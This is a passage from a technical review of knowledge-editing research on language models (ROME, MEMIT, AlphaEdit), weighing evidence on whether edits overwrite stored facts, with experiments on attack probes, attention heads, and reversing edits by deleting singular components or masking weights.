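One attack probe is a Wikipedia summary whose first word is "Toronto", followed by a prompt for the location of the CTV Television Network's headquarters. If a late head attended to "Toronto" in the prefix and copied it to the last position, the original answer would appear there in the later layers. The head would get a high LOPH score, its main directions would decode to "Toronto", and zeroing it would lower the probability of "Toronto". So copying alone would produce all the main results about heads, even in a model with no remaining link between CTV and Toronto. Knowing which tokens the heads attend to would help distinguish copying from recall, but Xie and colleagues don't report this.

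One of the paper's results gives copying some support. Patching only the subject's vector from the probe run into the ordinary run, whose prompt has no prefix, lowered the new answer's probability, but the original answer did not overtake it. The patched vector carried a weakened new answer, so any surviving route from the subject to the original answer had a good chance to put the original ahead. The original overtook the new answer only when the patched vector came from the last position, which could attend directly to the prefix in the probe run. The results are averages, and they don't rule out a surviving route that was too weak to put the original ahead, but they are what one would expect if the prefix supplied much of the original answer.

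### Memory heads and context heads

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) studies how models choose between a remembered answer and one in the prompt. The researchers told models a false capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. The true answer, Warsaw, wasn't in the prompt, so a model that gave it was recalling it from its parameters. They paired 248 countries with each other's capitals to make 62,992 prompts.

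They measured how much each head in Pythia-1.4b, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, added to the logits of the two cities. Some heads, which they called memory heads, consistently favoured the remembered city. Others, the in-context heads, favoured the city in the prompt. Multiplying the output of one memory head by −0.7 raised the share of in-context answers from 26% to 86% and cut remembered answers from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head had a smaller effect, raising remembered answers only to 50%.

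That memory head was narrow in scope. Its main singular vectors decoded to geographical words. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on CounterFact prompts, both remembered and in-context answers became less common. This matters because Xie and colleagues built one of their two test sets from CounterFact, which covers employers, languages and many other subjects.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, found the same two kinds of head in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Removing the heads that worked against memory raised the use of remembered capitals from 49.7% to 93.7% on average across eight models. Removing the heads that worked against the prompt raised the use of the prompt's answer from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads they identified on capitals also affected questions about official languages, countries and continents, though these are also geographical.

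The prompts in these studies are the reverse of the attack probes. In the capital-city prompts, the original answer is in the parameters and a false one is in the prompt. In an attack probe, the original answer is in the prompt and the new one is in the edited matrix. The original may or may not also remain elsewhere in the parameters, so a head that promotes it in a probe could be a memory head or a context head.

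Another experiment by Jin and colleagues is closer to the attack probes. They gave GPT-2 XL two statements, one with the true capital and one with a false capital, and the model chose the true one 97.6% of the time. They then blocked the last position's attention to different parts of the prompt to see where the answer came from. The model now copied the capital from the statement instead of extracting it from the country's name. So when a prompt contains an answer that the model also remembers, the model may copy it because that is easier than recalling it. Four of these researchers also worked on the study of superficial editing.

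Work on a smaller GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, suggests that heads may respond to the prompt even when they favour the remembered answer. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 CounterFact prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model preferred the false answer in 96% of cases. All the highly active heads attended to the word "Google", whichever answer they helped. Those that helped "Apple" did so mainly by lowering the score of "Google". With LOPH, such heads are less likely to be mistaken for heads that carry the original answer, because a head must promote that answer itself to get a high score. But the result shows that late heads can depend strongly on an answer in the prompt.

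The labels probably don't carry over to the models in the editing study. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of LLaMA3-8B. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) reports that, in experiments on the ParaConflict benchmark, heads can switch between the two roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and the effects of several interventions don't necessarily add up. A head's behaviour on questions about capitals is therefore a poor guide to what it does after an edit, so researchers would have to test the particular heads that bring back the original answer.

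### Experiments that could separate copying from recall

Three controls would do much to settle the question, but none of them appears in the main text or appendix of the published study.

| Control | Expected if the heads copy | Expected if the heads recall |
|---|---|---|
| The prefix names Chicago instead of Seattle | The same heads promote Chicago | The same heads promote Seattle, or neither city |
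| The unedited model gets the ordinary prompt | The heads add little to Seattle | The heads promote Seattle |
| A prompt brings back Seattle without containing or describing it | The heads add little to Seattle | The heads promote Seattle |

The first control takes the least work, since all three kinds of prefix are easy to make for another city. If prefixes about Seattle bring back "Seattle" in 60% of cases and prefixes about Chicago produce "Chicago" in 55%, the stored fact explains little. If the Chicago figure is 5%, simple copying can't be the main explanation. The two cities should be about equally common in the training data, because Yu and colleagues found that models were less likely to adopt a city from the prompt if its name was common.

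The unedited model shows what the heads did before the edit. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for whole layers by subtracting each component's contribution in the original model from its contribution in the edited one:

$$\Delta C_{l,c}(y) = C^{\text{edit}}_{l,c}(y) - C^{\text{base}}_{l,c}(y)$$

Here $c$ is the attention or MLP part of layer $l$, and $y$ is the answer. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, attention and MLPs in the middle layers together suppressed the original answer after successful edits. Applying the same subtraction to each head on attack probes could show whether a prefix restores contributions that the edit removed. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) points out that the study of superficial editing explains why edits fail but not what suppresses the original answer when they work, and the subtraction could also help with this gap.

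A head that promotes "Seattle" in the unedited model might still copy it on an attack probe, because one head can both recall and copy. It might also have depended on information at the subject that the edit replaced. This control is therefore most useful for ruling out heads that never promote "Seattle" without the prefix, since they are probably not recalling it.

Prompts that don't contain the original answer would give the clearest evidence of recall. Deleting "Toronto" from the Wikipedia summary wouldn't be enough, because a model could still work out the city from "the most populous city in Canada". The two-step questions on which edited models return to "Madrid" are more suitable, as long as the model hasn't memorised the answer to the whole question. If the same late heads promoted "Madrid" on these questions, and zeroing them removed that answer, the heads could not be copying it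 from the prompt.

Jin and colleagues' method for finding context heads could serve as a fourth control. They replaced the answer in the prompt with a placeholder token and recorded each head's output. They then ran the full prompt with one head set to its output from the placeholder prompt and all the others fixed at their normal outputs. If replacing "Seattle" in the prefix with the placeholder removed a head's support for "Seattle", the head would depend on that word.

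Even if an edited model copied "Seattle" from a prefix, the edit might not have overwritten the fact. GPT-2 XL copied capitals that it could also recall without copying, so an edited model's weights could still link the Space Needle to Seattle even if the model didn't use that link on that prompt.

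## Undoing edits by removing parts of the edited weights

With attack probes, it is hard to tell whether the original answer comes from the model or from the prompt. Removing the edit from the weights avoids this problem because the prompt can stay the same, so if the model goes back to "Seattle", it can't have copied the word from the prompt. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this as a defence against malicious edits. It needs neither the original weights nor any information about which fact the edit changed.

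### Finding the edit among the largest components

The method uses singular value decomposition to split the edited matrix into a sum of components $\sigma_i u_i v_i^T$, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each component measures how much of the key lies along the input direction $v_i$, multiplies that amount by the strength $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along the output direction $u_i$. The input directions are mutually perpendicular, and so are the output directions. Xie and colleagues also applied singular value decomposition to attention heads.

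A ROME update has the same form as one of these components, $r q^T$, where $a(k) = q^Tk$ is the share of the edit that key $k$ receives. Its strength is the length of $r$ times the length of $q$. If the update's directions were perpendicular to everything in the original matrix, it would appear in the sum as a separate component. It would come first if, for example, its strength were 10 and the strongest original component had a strength of 4. In practice the directions overlap, so the update mixes with the existing components, and a weaker update spreads over more of them.

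Youssef and colleagues compared the update with each component by cosine similarity. In GPT2-XL, the similarity with the first component was 0.98, so the two were nearly parallel. In GPT-J, it was 0.77 for the first component and 0.45 for the second. In Llama 3 8B, the first four components had similarities of 0.20, 0.37, 0.25 and 0.29. The measure covers only one of the two directions that define a component, so a high value doesn't prove that the whole component matches.

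Each similarity for Llama 3 is low, but their squares can be added because the components' directions are perpendicular. Allowing for the reported spread between edits, the first four components account for roughly 60% of the update's squared length along that direction, and the first fifteen for nearly 80%. Most of the edit is therefore still in the top components, but it is spread across several of them.

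A second experiment confirms how prominent the new answer is in the edited weights. Youssef and colleagues gave the model five meaningless tokens as a fixed input, swapped in one edited matrix after another, and trained the rest of the edited layer so that the model would output each matrix's new answer. The input contained nothing about the subject, so the model had to get the answer from the matrix. On matrices it hadn't seen in training, the model produced the new answer for 99% of ROME edits in GPT2-XL and 91% in Qwen2.5-7B. They didn't train the model to output the original answer.

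### Dropping the top components

To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues delete the $k$ strongest components. They tested this on 310 single ROME edits from CounterFact. They counted how often the model's next token matched the one it predicted before the edit, and how often it still matched the edited answer. These are the results in percent, for one deleted component and for the number that worked best.

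| Model | Original, $k=1$ | New, $k=1$ | Best $k$ | Original, best $k$ | New, best $k$ | Neither, best $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1 | 7.4 | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 60.7 | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 95.5 | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 62.9 | 13 | 62.9 | 26.1 | 11.0 |

The method removes edits more reliably than it restores original answers. After the method was applied, GPT-J almost never gave the new answer, but in about 18% of cases it predicted something other than its original token.

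The "original" figures also count matches with the unedited model's first token, which often didn't state the fact, so they aren't recall rates for facts. For example, GPT-J originally continued "Malha, in" with "the state of São", and after the reversal with "the north of the country". This counts as a success because both begin with "the". A more convincing example is GPT2-XL, whose answer for the headquarters of the Hellenic Army went back from Glasgow to Athens. But in Llama 3, the edit changed the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship from Canada to Belgium, and the reversal then changed it to the United States. It would be better to test only facts that the unedited model completes correctly, as Xie and colleagues did.

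The full output distributions are stronger evidence than the first tokens. Youssef and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far each distribution was from the unedited model's. Deleting 15 components reduced the average divergence from 6.04 to 0.01 in GPT2-XL, from 11.57 to 0.22 in GPT-J, from 10.07 to 0.60 in Llama 3, and from 8.99 to 1.53 in Qwen. GPT2-XL's predictions on the edited prompts were therefore almost identical to those before the edit.

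Deleting these components seems to do little other harm. Youssef and colleagues varied $k$ from 0 to 15 on ordinary Wikipedia text and counted the different continuations each model produced. An unedited GPT-J averaged 1.37 and an edited one 2.46. Llama 3 did about as well on six language benchmarks after reversal as it did with the edit in place.

### Why the old answer can return

These results seem to conflict with the ROME formula, in which the old value cancels exactly at the edited key $k_*$. To see why they don't, suppose that the top component's input direction is $\hat{q}$, which is $q$ scaled to length 1. Deleting the component gives

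$$W'(I - \hat{q}\hat{q}^T) = W(I - \hat{q}\hat{q}^T)$$

because the update responds only to the part of a key that lies along $\hat{q}$. What remains is the original matrix with one input direction blanked out. It treats $k_*$ as if the part along $\hat{q}$ were missing, and the original answer returns if $W$ already mapped the rest of the key towards it.

The edit left the matrix's response to the rest of the key unchanged. It added a correction, $r = v_* - Wk_*$, whose second term cancels the old value. Deleting the component removes both the new value and this cancellation.

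The two-dimensional example shows when this fails. The edited matrix splits into a component of strength 1 and one of strength 0.5:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Deleting the first part leaves only the second, which changes the output at the key (0.6, 0.8) from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.4, 0). The new answer is gone and the original answer leads, but with only two fifths of the strength it had before the edit. At the edited key (1, 0), the output is (0, 0), so the original answer is not restored.

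Nothing returns in the example because it takes $C$ to be the identity matrix, which makes $q$ parallel to $k_*$. Removing that direction therefore removes the whole key. In a real model, whitening turns $q$ away from $k_*$, so part of the key remains. The results for GPT2-XL suggest that this part is usually enough, at least with help from the other layers.

Reversing the edit gives better evidence that the original fact survives than the 6,399 dimensions of key space that the edit doesn't affect, because reversal is tested on keys that real prompts produce. Deleting the component from the edited weights has the same effect as removing the part of a real prompt's key that lies along one direction, and the model then usually predicts what it did before the edit. So the edited matrix still contains an old association that works on most of a real key.

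It is less clear how much of the answer comes from the edited matrix. Hase and colleagues found that ROME works about equally well in layers that seem to contribute little to a fact. If the edited layer never contributed much to "Seattle", deleting the update may only stop it from interfering with other layers that do. Zeroing the entire matrix would help distinguish these possibilities. If "Seattle" still returned, the other layers must be able to produce it without that matrix. We also can't tell from the experiment whether attention heads store the fact, because neither the edit nor its reversal changes their weights.

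### Edits spread over several matrices

In these experiments, MEMIT and AlphaEdit each change five matrices, and Youssef and colleagues deleted the same number of components from each matrix. They tested single edits, 1,000 edits made at once, and 1,000 edits made in ten successive batches, though not for every model. The table gives the highest percentage of original tokens recovered, with the number of deleted components in brackets.

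| Method | Model | One edit | 1,000 at once | 1,000 in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | – | – | 81 (750) |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | – | 59 (105) | 59 (125) |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 75 (54) | 67 (490) | – |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 55 (33) | 47 (1,065) | 49 (565) |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 81 (475) | 81 (550) | 81 (465) |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 64 (2,162) | 63 (1,065) | 62 (1,165) |

Reversing a single AlphaEdit edit takes hundreds or thousands of deletions. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit's projection, which makes the update less prominent. Reading the new answer out of the edited weights also failed for AlphaEdit, with accuracy below 3%.

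The Llama 3 result is hard to interpret as recovering a fact from the edited matrices. Each of these matrices has at most 4,096 components, so the best setting for a single edit deleted the strongest half of five matrices. The model still predicted its original token 64% of the time. Either the weaker components are enough to recall most of these answers, or the rest of the model produces many of them with little help from the edited layers. Generic first tokens such as "the" probably raise the figure too.

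However, deleting more of an edited matrix doesn't always bring back the original answer. With MEND, deleting one component from each edited matrix in GPT-J recovered 71% of the original tokens, but deleting a second reduced this to 11%. The new answer was gone in both cases, so the second component must have contained something the model needed.

### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Deleting whole components removes every edit in the matrix. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) tries to reverse chosen edits and leave the others in place. Its method takes the strongest 256 components in GPT2-XL, or 512 in larger models, and multiplies each entry of their input and output directions by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1. It then rescales each direction to its original length.

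Training adjusts the gates until the model's predictions on rephrased prompts for the chosen facts match those of a reference model. The original model isn't available, so the reference is the edited model with all the strongest components deleted. A penalty discourages changes at token positions other than the subject's last. The training uses no information about the edits that should stay.

In the main experiment, the researchers made 100 edits and reversed 50 of them. The table shows the CounterFact results on rephrased prompts, in percent. For the 50 reversed edits, it shows agreement with the unedited model before and after the reversal. For the other 50, it shows agreement with the edited model after the reversal.

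| Method | Model | Chosen facts, before | Chosen facts, after | Other facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 21 | 96 | 74 |
| ROME | Mistral 7B | 31 | 84 | 90 |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 28 | 76 | 84 |
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | 47 | 82 | 84 |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 24 | 62 | 70 |
| MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | 21 | 59 | 55 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 33 | 84 | 84 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 26 | 50 | 57 |

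With ROME in GPT2-XL, deleting all of the strongest components would have left only 21% of the other facts as they were in the edited model, so the gates are far more selective than full deletion. Reversing one edit at a time usually does less damage than reversing many together. In Llama 2 7B with ROME, agreement on the other facts was 93% when the method reversed a single edit and 75% when it reversed 50.

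The researchers conclude that each edit occupies a small part of the strongest components, and that a moderate number of edits overlap little enough to separate. (*One Mask to Rule Them All* instead looks for a single mask that works across edits.) Edits become harder to separate as they accumulate. After 1,000 edits to GPT2-XL with SimIE, a variant of ROME for long sequences of edits, reversing 50 facts restored 92% of the original predictions but preserved only 36% of the other edits. With AlphaEdit in the same model, reversal restored 80% and preserved 76%. With MEMIT in Llama 3, both figures were below 31%. There, the edited model agreed with the unedited one on none of the chosen facts, even for rephrased prompts, so the edits had probably disrupted much more than the facts they targeted.

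This experiment is weaker evidence than the simple deletions that the old facts survived. GPT2-XL has about 2 million gates, and Llama 3 has about 9 million for each edited matrix. With so many adjustable numbers and a target distribution to match, training could produce the original answer even if the matrix no longer contained a usable association. Results on the original editing prompts, which the researchers held out of training, give this concern some support. On the chosen ROME facts, agreement with the unedited model was 59% in GPT2-XL, 49% in Mistral and 46% in Llama 3, well below the figures for rephrasings. But it was 5% or less before the reversal, so the gates' effect extended beyond the training prompts. The edit is also likely to be strongest on its own prompt, and so harder to remove there.

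### Inverse edits and fine-tuning

A more obvious way to undo an edit is to make a second one in the opposite direction. *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing* (Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and found that models could largely return to their earlier behaviour, apart from rare collapses with ROME. But the second edit itself supplies the old answer. ROME can write "Seattle" into a model that has never connected it with the Space Needle, so we can't tell from a successful reversal whether the first edit left the old association in place.

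Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, fine-tuned edited models on commonsense reasoning and question-answering datasets. Many edits stopped working, even though this unrelated data supplied no answers for the edited facts. In Llama 2, for example, fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, reduced the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on ZsRE from 93% to 50%.

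When fine-tuning removes an edit, the original answer doesn't necessarily return. Llama and GPT models often gave a common word of the same type instead. For example, one edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model said London. In the three examples of erased edits that Cheng and colleagues print, the model returned to the original answer once and gave neither the original nor the edited answer twice, but the paper doesn't report how common each outcome is.

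Their CounterFact scores give some indirect evidence that fine-tuning did not generally bring back the original answers. For 100 of these edits, the unedited Llama 2 had an efficacy score of 20%. AlphaEdit raised the score to between 87% and 100%, depending on the number of edits. Full fine-tuning then reduced it to 48–49%, whether there had been 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits. A model with no preference between the original and edited answers would score about 50%. If the original answers had generally come back, the score should have fallen much closer to 20%.

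Fine-tuning changed the models' internal vectors far more than editing did and may have damaged the old associations along with the new ones, so its results don't show that the edits overwrote the original facts. Deleting a few components is a better test of what the edit itself destroyed because it leaves nearly all the weights unchanged. The effect of fine-tuning could be tested by fine-tuning the unedited model on the same data and prompting it for where Laurent Cars worked. If it also output London, the edit wouldn't be the cause of the loss of Paris.

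An edit can also fail when the edited weights haven't changed. In Llama 2 with 100 AlphaEdit edits, fine-tuning only the other layers reduced efficacy, the share of edits where the new answer beats the original, from 96% to 72%. After fine-tuning all layers, efficacy was 98%. The new answer depends on how later layers use the edited matrices' output, as well as on the matrices themselves.

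## Whether edits work by drawing attention to the new answer

Deleting a few components of an edited matrix can bring back the original answer, but this doesn't explain what kept that answer out of the output. *One Mask to Rule Them All*, published in the Findings of the ACL in July 2026, argues that ROME and MEMIT leave the original fact stored in the model. Two of its four researchers also worked on the deletion method. In their example, an edit makes a model answer that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. They argue that the edited matrix writes an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, and that later attention layers respond to it so heavily that "radium" no longer reaches the output. They call this over-attention.

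This goes further than the hypothesis of a competing association, which leaves open how the new answer wins. The argument has four premises:

- Deleting one fixed set of weights reverses many unrelated edits, so the edits share a mechanism.
- The original answers come back, so the edits never erased them.
- Late attention layers contribute far more to the answer after an edit, and the deletion removes this excess, so over-attention is the mechanism.
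- ROME usually fails if those weights are unavailable, so edits can't do without the mechanism.

### One mask for thousands of edits

The researchers train a mask $K$, a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix $W'$. Multiplying the two entry by entry, written $W' \odot K$, deletes every weight where the mask has a zero. Each training example is a different edit with its own edited matrix, but all of them share the one mask, so it can't specialise in a single fact. Training minimises

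$$\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \max(0,\; s - s_{\max}) + \max\left(0,\; \delta - \log\frac{P(o)}{P(o^*)}\right)$$

The first term keeps the masked model's predictions close to the unedited model's. The second penalises deleting more than $s_{\max} = 10\%$ of the weights. The third raises the original answer's probability relative to the new one's until, with $\delta = 3$, the original is about 20 times as probable. The mask's entries vary between 0 and 1 during training. Afterwards the researchers round them, using a different threshold for each model, so the final share of deleted weights can exceed 10%.

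For ROME, they trained on 3,000 separate edits covering ten relations and tested on 1,700 unseen edits from the same relations. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once, trained a mask for the last edited layer only, and tested it on a batch of 1,000 different edits. The table gives the test results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | Model | Weights deleted | Original beats new | Top prediction as before the edit | Perplexity: unedited / edited / masked |
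|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8 / 44.5 / 25.7 |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5 / 9.6 / 10.1 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4 / 8.1 / 7.8 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8 / 17.9 / 19.0 |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5 / 10.8 / 12.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4 / 7.7 / 7.7 |

Without the mask, the original answer beat the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. The mask also repaired some of the damage that ROME did to GPT-2 XL. After one edit that had wrecked the model, the mask lowered perplexity from about 22 million to 55. In LLaMA, the mask caused some damage, most noticeably after MEMIT.

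### What the deleted weights have in common

The mask acts on whole weights, so it can't remove the edit without also removing part of the original matrix. Writing the edited matrix as $W' = W + \Delta$ gives

$$W' \odot K = W \odot K + \Delta \odot K$$

Each zero in the mask removes both the original weight and the edit's change to it. A mask can therefore reverse the effect of an edit without removing any of the edit's changes. Suppose the new answer's lead over the original is the sum of two weights, 3 and −4. The lead is −1, so the model gives the original answer. An edit changes the second weight to −2, which raises the lead to 1, and the model gives the new answer. If the mask then removes the first weight, which the edit never changed, the lead falls to −2 and the model gives the original answer again.

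Something like this seems to happen in the real models. ROME had made large changes to only 18% of the deleted weights. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All*, the update's size at the masked positions was 1.85 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 18.47 over the whole matrix. These values look too large to be averages per weight. If they are norms or totals, part of the gap exists because the mask covers only a tenth of the positions. Even so, the mask must leave most of each update in place.

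Another experiment in the appendix supports the same conclusion. The researchers compared deleting the largest weights of the edited matrix with restoring those weights to their values before the edit. Deleting them reversed far more edits. If the reversal came only from removing the edit, restoring the old values should have worked at least as well.

Still, a fixed disturbance to the matrix couldn't by itself favour the right answer for 1,700 different subjects. The mask must be acting on something the edits share, such as their strength or a direction they all write in. The mask's deletions are concentrated in a few of the matrix's 1,600 outputs. In GPT-2 XL, it removed 74.6% of the weights that feed output 214, while most outputs kept over 90% of theirs. Edits changed the activity of the most heavily pruned outputs in later layers, and the mask moved that activity back towards normal.

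A shared component like this is not very surprising, because the same optimiser produces every value and the same matrix $C$ shapes every update. Each update could also contain information specific to its fact. The mask is therefore good evidence that ROME edits share a weak point, but not that this weak point is how they work.

The appendix doesn't include the obvious control, a random mask that deletes the same share of weights, but it does compare the trained mask with simpler rules. Deleting the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most reversed over 90% of edits. Deleting whole groups of weights, chosen by their size or activity, reversed edits roughly in proportion to the share deleted, and reached 90% only when nearly the entire matrix was deleted. Deleting a random 10% of the weights would probably reverse few edits, so the missing control is unlikely to overturn the result.

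If the 90% figure holds for deleting weights as well as restoring them, as the description implies, then GPT-2 XL usually prefers the original answer even when almost all of the edited matrix has been deleted. The preference must then come from other layers. This would be better evidence that the original association survives than the trained mask is, because nobody optimised these deletions to favour the original answer.

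### How much of the original answer returns

The researchers trained the mask to favour original answers but tested it on 1,700 subjects outside its training data, so it can't contain the right answers for them. On this point it is stronger evidence than the adjustable gates that *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* trains on the same facts it reverses.

The main score is still easy to overinterpret because it compares only two answers. If a mask cancelled the new answer's advantage in a model with no information about the subject, the original answer would rank higher about half the time. So 50% is a more useful baseline for the table's 68–82% than the edited model's near-zero score. When the researchers applied the ROME masks to 1,000 edits from ten other relations, the score was 77% in GPT-2 XL but 59% in LLaMA. A better test would check whether the masked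 model also ranks Seattle above Chicago, an answer that neither the edit nor the training favoured.

The unedited model's score on these facts is missing too. Meng and colleagues found that unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the true answer to the false one for about 78% of CounterFact facts. The mask's 82% comes from a different sample, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the mask may well make some original answers more probable than they were before editing. The unedited model gave the original answers an average probability of only 4.5%.

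Agreement with the unedited model's top prediction avoids some of these problems. It rose from 14.4% or less before masking to between 60% and 78% after. The researchers don't say how many of these predictions were actual answers rather than words like "the", which inflated the same measure in the deletion experiments.

The LLaMA probabilities are also far lower than those in other studies. After ROME edits, the new answer had an average probability of about 0.0002, compared with 0.000025 for the original answer in the unedited model. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports probabilities of over 99% for answers inserted with ROME and about 60% for facts the model had learned in training. Yet the edits clearly affected LLaMA, because its top prediction changed in 99.5% of cases. The calculation may have scored the wrong token, for example the answer without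 the space that normally precedes it. If so, the measurements of what each layer contributes to LLaMA's answers would also be unreliable.

### Attention weights and what attention carries

To find out how edits change the computation, the researchers used the logit lens to measure how much each MLP and attention layer added to the answer's score for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP layer contributed 4.55 to the new answer after a ROME edit, 35 times the 0.13 it had contributed to the original answer before the edit. Attention contributions jumped in the layers just above. In LLaMA, the edited layer's contribution changed only modestly, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT produced smaller changes in each edited layer, followed by similar rises in attention contributions in higher layers. The mask removed most of the excess in GPT-2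 XL and all of the late rise in LLaMA.

"Over-attention" suggests that the model puts too much weight on the edited token. The logit lens doesn't measure that. An attention head adds

$$c(o^*) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, s_j(o^*)$$

to the score of the new answer, where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$, and $s_j(o^*)$ is how strongly that token's vector, after the head has transformed it, favours the answer. Suppose the head gives the subject a weight of 0.2. If an edit raises the subject's support for "Paris" from 1 to 20, the head's contribution grows from 0.2 to 4 with no change in attention. The head is doing what it always did, but with a different vector.

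Such an increase would appear under either hypothesis. ROME writes the new answer at the last subject position, and only attention can carry it from there to the last position, so even an edit that completely erased "Seattle" would have to use this route. A 35-fold increase is also expected from the method, because the optimiser puts enough of the new answer into one layer to outweigh everything else.

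Part of the increase may arise because the model gives the edited answers much higher probabilities than it gave the original ones. In GPT-2 XL, the original answers had an average probability of 4.5% before editing, and the new answers averaged 87% after it. Comparing the edits with unedited answers that also have probabilities of about 87% would show whether edited answers rely unusually heavily on attention or just have high probabilities.

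Other studies also report that attention delivers the new answer fairly late. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, a ROME edit at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B changed the capital of Madagascar to Berlin, but "Berlin" became the top prediction only from layer 23. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) found a shorter delay in a medium-sized GPT-2, where the new answer's rank peaked a few layers above the one edited with ROME. After fine-tuning a single layer, the rank improved abruptly at that layer, so an edit to an MLP doesn't always need later attention to make its answer visible.

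*The Anatomy of an Edit* also found that attention in the middle and late layers contributed most to promoting the new answer in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. But the same pattern appeared with fine-tuning and with editing through the prompt, which changes no weights. Attention's role therefore can't depend on the particular weights that the mask deletes.

The two studies interpret the MLPs' role differently. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, the MLPs above the edited layer contributed about as much to new answers after editing as they had to original answers before. The researchers take this to mean that the MLPs are still processing the original fact, but it could equally mean that they now process the new answer as they did the old one. *The Anatomy of an Edit* found that MLPs help suppress the original answer, which also suggests that attention doesn't do this alone.

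### Editing without the extra attention

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured attention weights directly in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. They found that edited models often put too much attention on the edited subject, which makes them give the new answer to questions about other facts. To prevent this, they added a penalty to the search for the new value. The penalty applies to any head that would attend to the subject more strongly than every head in the same layer of the unedited model.

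If edits depended on the extra attention, this penalty should make them fail. With ROME, success on the edited prompt fell only from 99.88% to 99.76% in GPT-J, and from 99.88% to 99.82% in Llama 3 8B. Success on rephrasings fell by about three percentage points in both. The penalty discourages extra attention but doesn't rule it out, so some probably remained. Still, large increases don't seem necessary for most edits.

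Results were more mixed in a smaller experiment with 100 edits in GPT-2 XL. Wang and colleagues stopped the optimiser from using the new value's effect on attention weights, so it could only search for a value that worked through the information the heads carry. About half of the edits still gave the new answer a probability above 95%. In the other half, success on the edited prompt fell from 98.4% with ordinary ROME to 71.4%. Some gap between the halves was inevitable because the researchers had sorted the edits by outcome. Still, about 86% of all the edits succeeded, and the edits that did badly were those where ordinary ROME had changed attention most.

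Attention weights could still shift as a side effect in this experiment. To rule that out, a researcher could run the edited model on the edited prompt with every attention weight fixed at its value in the unedited model. If "Paris" still came first, the changed vector would be enough to produce it. Wang and colleagues ran a partial version of this test in GPT-J on questions about other facts, restoring the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers at a time. This made the unwanted new answer up to 90% less probable, but they don't report the same test for the edited prompt.

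### The blocking test

The researchers who developed the mask have a different argument that edits need over-attention. When they kept the mask active while ROME made its edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that ROME can't find another way to insert a fact.

But ROME calculates its update with a fixed formula that assumes all the weights are available, so it doesn't search for another way to make the edit. If the mask then deletes a tenth of the result, this is much the same test as applying the mask to a finished edit, which we already know most edits fail.

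The remaining weights could hold the new value. For each output $i$ of the matrix, a masked edit has to satisfy a single equation:

$$\sum_j K_{ij}\, W'_{ij}\, k_j = v_i$$

Here $k$ is the edited key and $v$ the value it should return. Each output of GPT-2 XL's matrix has 6,400 weights, and about 1,600 of them remain even for output 214. As long as one of these multiplies a nonzero entry of the key, there is a solution. That solution might disturb other facts more than ROME does, which would be worth measuring. A fair test of necessity would give the editor the mask in advance and let it find the best update using the remaining weights. If that update also failed, or succeeded only by increasing attention in the same way, the claim would be much stronger.

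The 38% is also further from complete failure than it looks. Unedited GPT-2 XL already scores about 22% on CounterFact if success means giving the new answer a higher probability than the original answer.

### Editing a model that has no attention

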